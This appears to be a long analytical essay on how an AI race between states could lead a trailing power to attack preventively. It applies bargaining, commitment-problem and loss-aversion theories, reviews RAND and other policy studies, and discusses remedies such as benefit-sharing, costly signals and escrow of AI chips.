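# Keeping an AI Race from Ending in Preventive Attack: What Rationalist and Loss-Aversion Theories Advise

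## Two explanations of why a state losing an AI race might attack

A preventive attack is force or sabotage that a state uses now because it expects the balance of power to turn against it later. Historians find this motive behind many decisions to go to war. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the idea because a large advance in AI might shift military and economic power from one state to another within a few years. They mostly have the United States and China in mind. The leading state is whichever is ahead in AI, and the trailing state is the rival that expects to fall further behind. The worry is that the trailing state's government will attack while it still has a chance of succeeding.

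How serious the worry is depends on what a lead in AI would bring. The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on its rivals and keep that position. In the online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance that a state which alone built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain such an advantage at more than 50 percent. That state might outgrow the rest of the world, deploy new kinds of weapons, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 percent, arguing that almost none of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably stop nuclear retaliation. Another expected foreign governments to see something more like the spread of computers than the arrival of the nuclear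 bomb. These are personal judgements, and nobody yet has a way to measure the probability.

Scholars explain preventive attack in two ways. Rationalist theories assume that leaders correctly weigh the harms, odds and benefits of war, and explain how such leaders could still end up fighting. Psychological theories start from experiments on how people choose under risk, especially the finding that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The two kinds of theory offer different advice to a government that wants to stay ahead without provoking a war.

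### Preventive and preemptive attack

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks by motive. A state preempts to gain the advantage of moving first when it believes the other side is about to strike, though it would rather have no war at all. A state attacks preventively because it would rather fight now than face the worse odds and harsher demands it expects later. Levy's 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* gives an Israeli example of each: the 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, and the 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive.

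People confuse preemption with prevention. Colin Gray, in a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, argued that the American debate of the 2000s over "preemption" had really been about prevention, which is much more controversial. The same confusion appears in writing on AI. Delaney describes a "pre-emptive war" to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, although nothing in that scenario requires the rival to be about to attack.

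Confusing preemption with prevention does practical harm because the two have different remedies. Forces that can survive a surprise attack remove much of the reason for preemption. They help create crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when tension is high. But they may do nothing to ease the fears of a government that expects no attack this month but dreads its position in ten years.

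Levy counts only military force as preventive war and treats covert action as an alternative to it. "Preventive attack" is broader and includes sabotage, which matters for AI because a trailing state could go after data centres or computer code without sending an army. Levy proposed in 1987 that the preventive motive grows with how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with tolerable losses. That last condition explains why weak states seldom attack preventively. A state that trails in AI fits the theory only if it is still strong enough in other respects to fight with tolerable losses. In the later article, Levy could think of no war that this motive had been sufficient to cause by itself.

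### Why a bargain should exist

Declining power does not, on its own, explain a war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the fighting would end in. Some bargain should therefore exist that both prefer to fighting, and an explanation of war has to show what kept them from reaching it.

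His illustration has two players dividing $100. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs A an amount *a* and its opponent B an amount *b*, both measured as shares of what is at stake. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* then leaves both better off than war. This interval, called the bargaining range, widens as the costs of war rise.

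Fearon's first main explanation for why rational governments might fail to settle inside the range is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or intentions and has reason to misstate. Suppose both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80. Fully rational players with the same facts could not disagree like this, so at least one player must know something the other does not.

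Fearon argues that states cannot easily solve this problem by telling each other what they know. Each side gains from looking stronger or more determined than it is, so the other has little reason to believe it. In a model in his appendix, a state can announce its willingness to fight before bargaining begins. The announcement changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war, as long as the other side does not randomise its demands. Disclosure can also give away a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, many Russians thought poorly of the Japanese army. The Japanese government could not have changed their minds just by talking, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

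AI fits this description well. Satellites can show how many data centres a rival has, as Delaney points out, but the algorithms inside stay hidden. They become even harder to observe once developers keep their best models for internal use.

Better information does not always bring peace, though, so something other than ignorance must be able to cause a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) objects that the standard models of private information imply that fully informed states would always settle. But the British government, which began the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out, became more willing to fight him as it grew surer of the answer.

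### The promise a leading state cannot make

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. No court or police force can make states keep their agreements.

An advantage to striking first can lead to preemption. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 game, if whoever strikes first wins three times in four, each player can expect $55 from striking first, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Crisis stability is gone, even though both players would prefer some peaceful splits to an even fight. If the first mover wins only three times in five, each player can expect only $40 from striking first, so a range of acceptable peaceful splits remains.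 Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often eliminates this range. He thinks it more often narrows the range and makes other disputes harder to settle.

Fearon considers preventive motives the more common of the two. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, and would gladly promise its rival good terms forever. Once it is stronger, however, it can demand more, and the rival will give way rather than fight at worse odds. Both governments foresee this. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects an invasion. This can happen without either state being mistaken or greedy. Before 1914, Russian leaders might well have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove Germany's and Austria's reason for a preventive war, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was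 not worth making.

Powell shows that one mechanism runs through preemption and prevention alike, and that the size and speed of the shift in power drive it. The side that is weak today has to buy off the side that is strong today. It can hand over everything on the table this year. Its promises about later years are believable only up to the point where, with its new strength, it would do better to fight than to pay. When power moves slowly, a run of moderate concessions can cover the difference. When power moves a long way in one step, they cannot, and the strong side fights while it is still strong, even if both governments know everything there is to know. (Powell's inequality states how large a shift is too large.)

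In a simple example, two states compete for a stake, such as influence over a region, worth 1 a year. The trailing state would win a war with probability 0.5 if it attacked now, but only 0.35 if it attacked after its rival's AI advance. War would do it lasting damage equal to 0.2 a year in either case. An attack is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 a year now and 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15 a year later.

At today's odds, if war costs the leading state anything at all, both governments prefer peace on any permanent split that gives the trailing state between 0.30 and 0.50 of the stake. But if the leading state drives the hardest bargain it can, as Fearon assumes a rising state will, it will offer only 0.15 after the advance, because the trailing state could then get no more by fighting. Even giving the trailing state the whole stake this year would not make up for this. The trailing state would get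 0.70 more this year than the 0.30 it could expect from fighting now, but it would then get 0.15 less each year, which would cancel the gain in less than five years. If it gives enough weight to the years after that, it does better by attacking now.

The leading state could offer benefit-sharing, a guaranteed part of the gains from advanced AI, worth 0.30 a year to the trailing state. Even after the advance, it would prefer giving up that share to fighting, since war would bring it only a 0.65 chance of the stake, minus its own costs. But it could then give less, because the trailing state could no longer credibly threaten to fight over the shortfall. Fearon notes that the problem also lies in the declining state's inability to commit, since it would not need to fight now if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms.

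A decisive strategic advantage removes even this room. The trailing state's chance of winning drops towards zero, and the most the leading state would concede to avoid war shrinks to what it would lose by fighting, which may be very little. Other countries could not punish the leading state for breaking a treaty either, which Delaney observes follows from the definition of such an advantage. A trailing government might therefore refuse to rely on any promise made before the advance.

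The example makes war look more effective than it is, because it assumes that victory settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticize the standard account for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection has some force for AI, since a raid on data centres might delay the leading state by only a year or two and leave its engineers and their knowledge in place. Levy notes that if an opponent can rebuild within a few years, the effects of a preventive strike may be too short-lived to justify the risk.

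### Losses and the reference point

So far we have assumed that an outcome of 0.15 a year is worth 0.15 a year to the trailing state, whatever it had before. Prospect theory drops that assumption. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman 1992) describes choice in two phases. People first form a picture of their options, which can change with the wording of the problem. They then judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they hope for or feel entitled to.

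Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Levy explains it with two positions, A and B, where A is better. A person at A will give up more to avoid dropping to B than the same person at B would give up to move up to A. In 1987, Levy used this finding to support his claim that states care more about losses than gains.

Loss aversion leads people to turn down bets that mix possible gains with possible losses, so it should keep a contented government cautious. The appetite for risk comes instead from diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. Losing $100 feels less than twice as bad as losing $50, so a person choosing between a certain loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing will tend to gamble. Tversky and Kahneman find that such gambling is widespread when people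 choose between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one, but that people play safe when the probability of a loss is low.

To the trailing state, living with its rival's advance looks like a sure loss, while attacking is a gamble with a real chance of ending up worse and some chance of losing nothing. How tempting the attack is depends on the reference point from which the government measures losses. A government that measures from an equal share of 0.5 sees a future share of 0.15 as a loss of 0.35, but one that has already come to terms with 0.15 sees no loss. Reframing means changing the reference point so that the same outcome no longer counts as a loss.

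Levy gives Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a good example of a risky decision for war by leaders who saw their power declining and their opportunities running out. The low-probability finding suggests, however, that leaders would take such a gamble when they regard decline as nearly certain but not when they regard it as a remote possibility. The experiments also may not predict how governments decide on war, because the subjects were individuals making choices about money, and a government is a group of people with advisers, rivals and a public.

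The commitment problem remains under prospect theory. Fearon assumed that leaders do not seek risk when he derived the range of bargains both sides would prefer to war. Powell argues that even risk-seeking leaders would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. The lottery fails as a settlement because they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

### Face

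Face is a government's standing with its public and other states. Concern for face is distinct from loss aversion, though writers often link them by reasoning that humiliation is a loss and leaders hate losses. Leaders can be loss-averse about something outsiders will never hear of, such as a secret estimate of the military balance, and those who aren't loss-averse can still protect their standing because they calculate that it serves their interests. Fearon describes governments that choose war over a concession because conceding would lead other states to think they could be pressured again. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

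The literature on preventive war also distinguishes between losing and losing face. Levy defines preventive war in terms of military power, but mentions a broader definition under which states also act to prevent a loss of status or prestige. The distinction matters for policy because reframing, if it works, changes how leaders themselves judge an outcome, while protecting face changes what others see them accept. A confidential channel might spare a government embarrassment but leave its leaders just as convinced that they are losing.

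| Why the trailing state might attack | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private information (rationalist) | Transparency and verification | Governments that agree on their relative strength and resolve can more easily find a bargain |
| Commitment problem (rationalist) | Credible commitments and benefit-sharing | A trailing state that can count on its later share gains less by fighting now |
| Loss aversion and risk-taking to avoid a sure loss (psychological) | Reframing | Leaders have less reason to gamble over an outcome that they do not count as a loss |
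| Concern for face (a separate idea, compatible with either theory) | Protecting the rival's face and avoiding public humiliation | A government can accept terms quietly that it would have to reject in public |

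## Judging how likely an attack is and what drives it

A government trying to avoid a preventive attack has to judge how likely one is and why its rival might launch it, because a remedy for one cause of war may do nothing about another. Inspections, for example, can correct a mistaken view of the military balance, but they won't reassure a government that sees the balance correctly and expects it to get worse.

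### When the temptation is greatest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) might tempt states into preventive war. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks. The American research organisation RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes from the RAND version in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter.

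One variable is the expected size and speed of the shift in the balance of power, which Powell also emphasised. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the shift is more gradual and the trailing state can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash also consider how effective the available kinds of force would be and what the attacker would lose by using them. A government may fear its rival's progress and still not attack because it has no way to stop it, or because the retaliation would be worse than its own decline.

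The remaining variable is whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. They may expect a war, or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. Britain lost ground to the United States around 1900 without attacking it, which would be hard to explain if decline alone were enough to cause an attack.

On this analysis, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's lead will last. These beliefs could be mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that adversaries who see American AI development as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. Clark thinks this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position, because explaining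 how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack.

Burdette and Demelash compared three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that, contrary to the usual worry, a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more likely attacker would therefore be the leading state, once it has AGI and sees its rival about to get it too. A plausible reason is that such a state no longer has to guess what AGI can do, and may have new weapons that make a strike easier. A government that leads in AI should therefore consider its own temptation to attack as well as its rival's. The trailing state may also come to fear a strike as it closes the gap, and so could be pushed to attack first.

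### Would rivals sabotage any bid for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect attacks to be far more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this prospect will deter such bids.

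Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarizes their main objections in RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for striking.

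If these objections are right, MAIM fails as a deterrent, but the attacks it relies on are also unlikely. The objections are strongest against attacks meant to destroy a rival's whole programme. A state that only wanted to slow its rival down would need to hit fewer targets and might accept an arbitrary time to attack.

How much time a rival would have to respond is also disputed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says China would probably have time to notice and respond if the "takeoff", or climb to artificial superintelligence (ASI), took months to years. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, though that would be surprising given how steady progress has been. It is unclear whether more time would make an attack more likely. A trailing state could use the time to catch up, bargain or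 spy, but also to prepare a better attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between MAIM's proponents and its critics. They give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing data centres would mean striking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the three authors think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

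Their claim that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence may not stay true. The same article quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A foreign government that takes this slogan literally could reasonably conclude that the United States expects AI to decide who holds power, even though the slogan does not show that Trump expects an intelligence explosion.

Rendall and colleagues also describe a less direct route to war. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The preventive motive could then contribute to a war even if no government decided to attack over AI alone.

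### What nuclear retaliation changes

All of this depends on whether advanced AI could undo nuclear deterrence. Some writers fear that it could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, who wrote on AI and the nuclear revolution in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that such efforts could be thwarted by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. IAPS gives the example of a state cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks so that a cyberattack cannot disable them.

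Rendall and colleagues think such predictions are very uncertain, and compare people who make them to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. That would be a failure of crisis stability, and any resulting attack would be preemptive.

The earlier example of two states competing for a stake worth 1 a year shows how much nuclear retaliation matters. With an even chance of winning and damage of 0.2 a year, the trailing state valued an attack at 0.30. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the expected damage to 0.6, the attack is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10 a year. The leading state's promises are still as hard to enforce, but the trailing state now does better to keep the peace even if it later gets no share at all.

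Even a small chance of nuclear war can have this effect. Suppose nuclear war would do the trailing state damage worth 20 a year. A 2 percent chance that an attack leads to nuclear war then adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to the expected damage, raising it from 0.2 to 0.6. The attack breaks even at a chance of 1.5 percent, so a government that puts the chance at 1 percent and expects to end up with nothing would still be tempted to attack. The numbers are invented, but they show that leaders who agree on nearly everything could reach opposite decisions because they judge the risk of escalation slightly differently.

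Some governments would also regard life under a rival's dominance as worse than having no share, because they expect the rival to overthrow or destroy them. If they value that future at −0.30 a year, an attack worth −0.10 is the better choice. A government could therefore accept the risks that Rendall and colleagues compare to those of the Cuban missile crisis.

Most governments are more likely to take limited action than to start an open war. Suppose the trailing state now receives 0.30 a year and expects 0.15 after its rival's advance. If covert sabotage has an even chance of delaying the advance by two years, the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.15. Sabotage is worth trying if the total expected losses from it, including the consequences of getting caught, are smaller than that. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war would reduce the state's expected payoff by 0.02 a year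 permanently, canceling the gain in less than eight years. Sabotage therefore appeals to a government that is almost sure the conflict won't escalate, perhaps because it expects to stay hidden or thinks its rival will tolerate a cyberattack.

The leading state can make attacks less effective without knowing what motivates them. The RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and puts avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. But hardening takes time, and a rival that sees it under way may conclude that it has to attack before the work is finished.

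### Evidence from games and an experiment

Nobody has observed a race to AGI between nuclear powers, so researchers also use games. RAND runs simulations for policymakers and industry leaders. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This shows that players can convince themselves to attack, but not how often real governments would, since the players will not suffer the retaliation.

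Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied conflict under tighter control. In late 2023 they recruited 296 students at Shandong University in China and paired them for 21 rounds. In each round, the two players divided a pie of tokens that they could exchange for money at the end. If both kept the status quo, each got half. If either challenged, the pie shrank by a tenth, the players divided the rest according to their relative strength, and each challenger paid 1 percent of the original pie. The established power began with a strength of 0.8 and lost 0.03 every round, while the rising power began with 0.2 and gained 0.03.

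In the first round, the established power could get 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.71 of the pie by challenging, compared with 0.5 in peace. Players who care only about money should challenge whenever their strength is above about 0.57. The established power should challenge in the first eight rounds and the rising power in the last eight, so conflict should occur in 16 of the 21 rounds, or 76 percent.

The researchers varied only how the pie changed over time. It started at 30,000 tokens and shrank by 1,000 a round for some pairs, stayed at 20,000 for others, and started at 10,000 and grew by 1,000 a round for the rest. The total over the whole game was the same in all three versions, and the prediction of 76 percent applies to each.

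| Pie | Rounds with conflict | Established power's challenge rate, rounds 1–8 | Rising power's challenge rate, rounds 14–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 73.7% | 77.9% | 86.2% |
| Constant | 67.8% | 67.8% | 89.5% |
| Growing | 58.4% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

Conflict differed significantly between the shrinking and growing pies (p = 0.011), but not between the constant and growing pies (p = 0.333). Early choices seemed to matter a lot. Pairs with a conflict in the first round had one in 78.0 percent of later rounds, compared with 37.7 percent for pairs that started peacefully.

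Jiang and colleagues attribute the results to reciprocity and the psychological cost of challenging someone who has been peaceful. When the pie is growing, the established power has more to gain from early restraint, because it hopes for restraint in return when the pie is large and the other player is strong. They built this model to fit results they already had, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

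Loss aversion is another possible explanation. With the shrinking pie, each player's peaceful share fell from 15,000 tokens to 5,000, so a player who compared it with earlier rounds would have seen peace as a loss. But in the first round, before anyone had lost anything, 83.3 percent of established powers challenged when the pie was about to shrink, compared with 56.0 percent when it was about to grow. Loss aversion could explain this gap only if players were reacting to losses they foresaw.

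The experiment is not a test of preventive attack, because a challenge changed how players divided that round's pie but had no effect on their later strength. The established power also started out ahead, so it resembles a leading state that is losing its monopoly more than it resembles a trailing state. What the experiment does suggest is that the same relative decline can produce different amounts of conflict depending on whether both sides expect to become richer. If that also holds for states, the huge economic gains that some people expect from AI could make a race less dangerous, provided that the trailing state expects to receive some of them. (Making such a promise believable is a separate problem.)

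To see whether the pattern might apply outside the laboratory, the researchers surveyed 813 Americans in January 2025. Respondents read about China's growing strength and estimated the chance that tensions with the United States would escalate into conflict within ten years. The average estimate was 31.6 percent if the global economy grew and 44.5 percent if it declined. Everyone saw both scenarios, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Counting only the first scenario each person saw, the averages were still 34.1 percent for growth and 43.4 percent for decline. The survey measured what the public thinks causes war, which is weak evidence about what governments would do.

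### Telling the causes apart

The first question, before choosing between the explanations, is whether the trailing state expects to be attacked soon. If it does, the danger is preemption, which calls for different remedies. A state might also sabotage its rival because it fears the rival will lose control of its AI. A government with this fear may care more about its rival's safety practices than about its own share of the gains. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a danger to everyone, including the state that wins the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend) could create conditions for cooperation.

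If neither applies, the signs below can help. They follow from the theories, and nobody has tested them as a set on real crises.

| Possible cause | Signs that point to it | Signs that point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | Officials find the terms on offer acceptable but ask who will enforce them in five years. They want their share early, or in a form their rival cannot take back. Urgency grows as the rival's advance approaches. | The government turns down a generous share that its rival could not take back. |
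| Private information | The two governments disagree about who is ahead or who would win. Demonstrations and intelligence finds change their demands. Each tests the other's resolve with small provocations. | Both governments' secret estimates agree, and the danger remains. |
| Loss frame | Officials judge offers against a position they once held or were promised, such as parity. They take risks to regain it but are cautious about making new gains. | The government takes equally large risks to make new gains. |

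The same behaviour often fits more than one row. A trailing state that rejects a share of the gains from AI may expect its rival to stop sharing them, think it could win more by fighting, or regard anything less than parity as a defeat. Japan's attack in 1941, Levy's example of risk-taking in decline, also fits Fearon's account of preventive war. The trailing state may also have a reason to misstate its motive. A government bluffing about its strength can claim to distrust its rival's promises, because that sounds better than asking for more.

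AI is likely to create several causes of attack at once. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both are problems of information, but they separately describe the fear that an intelligence explosion will shift the balance, and two perfectly informed governments could share that fear.

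Disagreement about the balance rules out a peaceful settlement only if it is large compared with the damage of war. Suppose the stake is worth 1, the trailing state puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, the leading state puts its own at 0.8, and war would do each of them damage worth 0.2. The trailing state will accept no less than 0.5 and the leading state no less than 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole stake. If nuclear risk raises the damage to 0.6 each, their minimum demands fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves plenty of room for a settlement. An analyst who finds that two governments disagree therefore still has to judge whether the disagreement is large enough to rule out a settlement.

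The best way to separate the causes is to change one feature of an offer at a time. If the leading state keeps the size of the share fixed but hands part of it over in advance, and its rival becomes more willing to agree, that points to a commitment problem. If new evidence about military strength changes the rival's demands while the terms stay the same, private information was probably part of the trouble. A loss frame would show up as a different response to the same terms when the leading state compares them with a different starting point. (How strongly leaders respond to such changes is a separate question.)

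Evidence from real negotiations is rarely this clear. An advance payment also makes the offer look larger to the rival, and it may reveal how much the leading state fears a war. Describing the same terms differently can make them easier to defend in public without changing what leaders privately count as a loss. Governments also tend to change several things at once, since they are trying to reach an agreement rather than isolate the effect of each change.

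Pressure for war that persists after the advance suggests loss aversion rather than a commitment problem. In the running example, once the advance has happened, the trailing state can get no more by fighting than the 0.15 it is offered, so a commitment problem alone should no longer create pressure for war. But a government that still measures its losses from an equal share may remain willing to gamble for years. This test works less well if AI keeps improving, because there may always be another advance to prevent.

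The most direct evidence would be the trailing government's own estimates. If its advisers value an attack at 0.30 a year and peace at 0.15, a decision to attack needs no psychological explanation. If they value the attack at 0.05 and leaders still favour it, something other than expected gains is motivating the leaders, possibly a loss frame or concern for face. But advisers may adjust their figures to suit leaders who have already decided, so estimates made before the leaders took a position are more useful.

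## Making promises of restraint and shared gains believable

In the running example, the trailing state needs a guaranteed 0.30 of the stake each year, but once the leading state has made its AI advance, it needs to give only 0.15. To keep the peace, the leading state has to make up the difference in advance or give its rival good reason to believe that it will keep giving it 0.30.

### Paying in advance

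What an advance payment can achieve depends on how much the trailing state values future benefits. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90 percent as much as the same benefit this year, and receiving 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Let *p* be the trailing state's chance of winning a war now, *p′* its chance after the advance, and *c* the damage that war would do it each year. An attack now is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ). The most the leading state can hand over this year is the whole stake. If it drives the hardest bargain it can in every later year, it will then give only *p′* − *c*. The trailing state therefore does better to attack if

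(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(*p′* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*p* − *p′*) > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*).

Powell derives an inequality of this form for a rising state that sets the terms each year. The left side is what the trailing state loses in later years as power shifts, and the right side is the most it can gain from one year of concessions. With *p* = 0.5, *p′* = 0.35, *c* = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.135 and the right side is 0.07, so the trailing state attacks. At this discount factor, receiving the whole stake for a year makes up for a fall of slightly less than 8 percentage points in its chance of winning, but in this example the chance falls by 15 points. A trailing state that cared less about the future, with δ below about 0.82, would accept the year's stake and keep the peace.

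The formula holds only while *p′* is at least as large as *c*. If *p′* is smaller, fighting later would be worse for the trailing state than getting nothing, so the leading state would not need to offer it anything. The trailing state then attacks if *p* − *c* is greater than 1 − δ, as it is in the example (0.30 > 0.10).

How long the disadvantage lasts also matters. If the trailing state expected to catch up within six years and recover its share of 0.30, a full year's stake would cover its losses in the meantime.

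The risk of attack depends heavily on who sets the terms after the advance. If the leading state would also lose 0.2 a year from war, it would concede up to 0.55 rather than fight, and the trailing state would accept anything above 0.15. The midpoint would give the trailing state 0.35, which is enough to prevent an attack. The running example doesn't meet Powell's general condition for war, which is stricter than the inequality above because it assumes that the rising state can credibly promise anything it would rather give up than fight over. The danger in the example therefore comes from the leading state's freedom to drive a hard bargain later, and a believable promise has to limit that freedom.

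### What breaking a promise must cost

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make such a promise. They focus on restraint, meaning that the American government would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. This is a more modest promise than a guaranteed share, because a government could keep it and still bargain hard over trade or influence. But an adversary has the same reason to doubt it.

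A costly signal is an act that others find credible because a state with hostile aims would not accept its costs. Patell and Guest use the term more broadly, to include acts whose costs change what a state will want to do later. They describe four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Does it punish a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
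| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad to show that it will defend an ally | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | Assets left with a third party | Yes |

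Sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. Suppose the leading state would lose 4 in a preventive war, and dominating its rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 4 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive government would spend up to 14, because the signal would both prevent the war and give it time to dominate its rival. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive government is therefore too large for the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Such spending may still help a little if voters are angrier when a government breaks a promise it has spent heavily on.

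Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes a government only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive government can make the same promise as a restrained one, so the trailing state learns nothing about its intentions. But if the penalty is large enough, an aggressive government will keep its promise too, and the trailing state doesn't need to know which kind it faces. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty is large enough only if it at least equals what an aggressive government would gain by exploiting its advantage.

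In the running example, the leading state gains 0.15 a year if it hands over 0.15 instead of the promised 0.30. With δ = 0.9, this gain is worth 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 over all future years, so a single penalty must exceed 1.5 times the yearly stake. If the leading state's advantage became so great that it could stop handing over anything, the penalty would have to exceed 3 times the yearly stake.

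A damaged reputation is unlikely to hurt the leading state that much. Audience costs are the political penalties a leader faces at home or abroad for failing to carry out a public promise or threat. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that supports using these costs to back assurances, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. They add that other countries might be unable to punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

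The power-shift problem is that a penalty that would deter a government today may be trivial after AI has made that government far richer and stronger. For example, if AI made the stake ten times as valuable, the penalty would have to exceed 15 times today's yearly stake.

A restrained president may also lose an election, or become more ambitious as domination starts to look achievable. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. In their model, the trailing state attacks if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive exceeds the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be five times as bad as war, that threshold is 20 percent. Because the advance might be several elections away, a promise that depends on one president's character does little to reassure the trailing state.

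### Escrow and locked weapons

Reducible costs avoid some of these weaknesses because they don't depend on voters or on other governments' goodwill. Patell and Guest's main example is escrow, in which the United States would leave money, computing power or other assets with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise.

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely, but the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Another option is to return the deposit some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of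 AI, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

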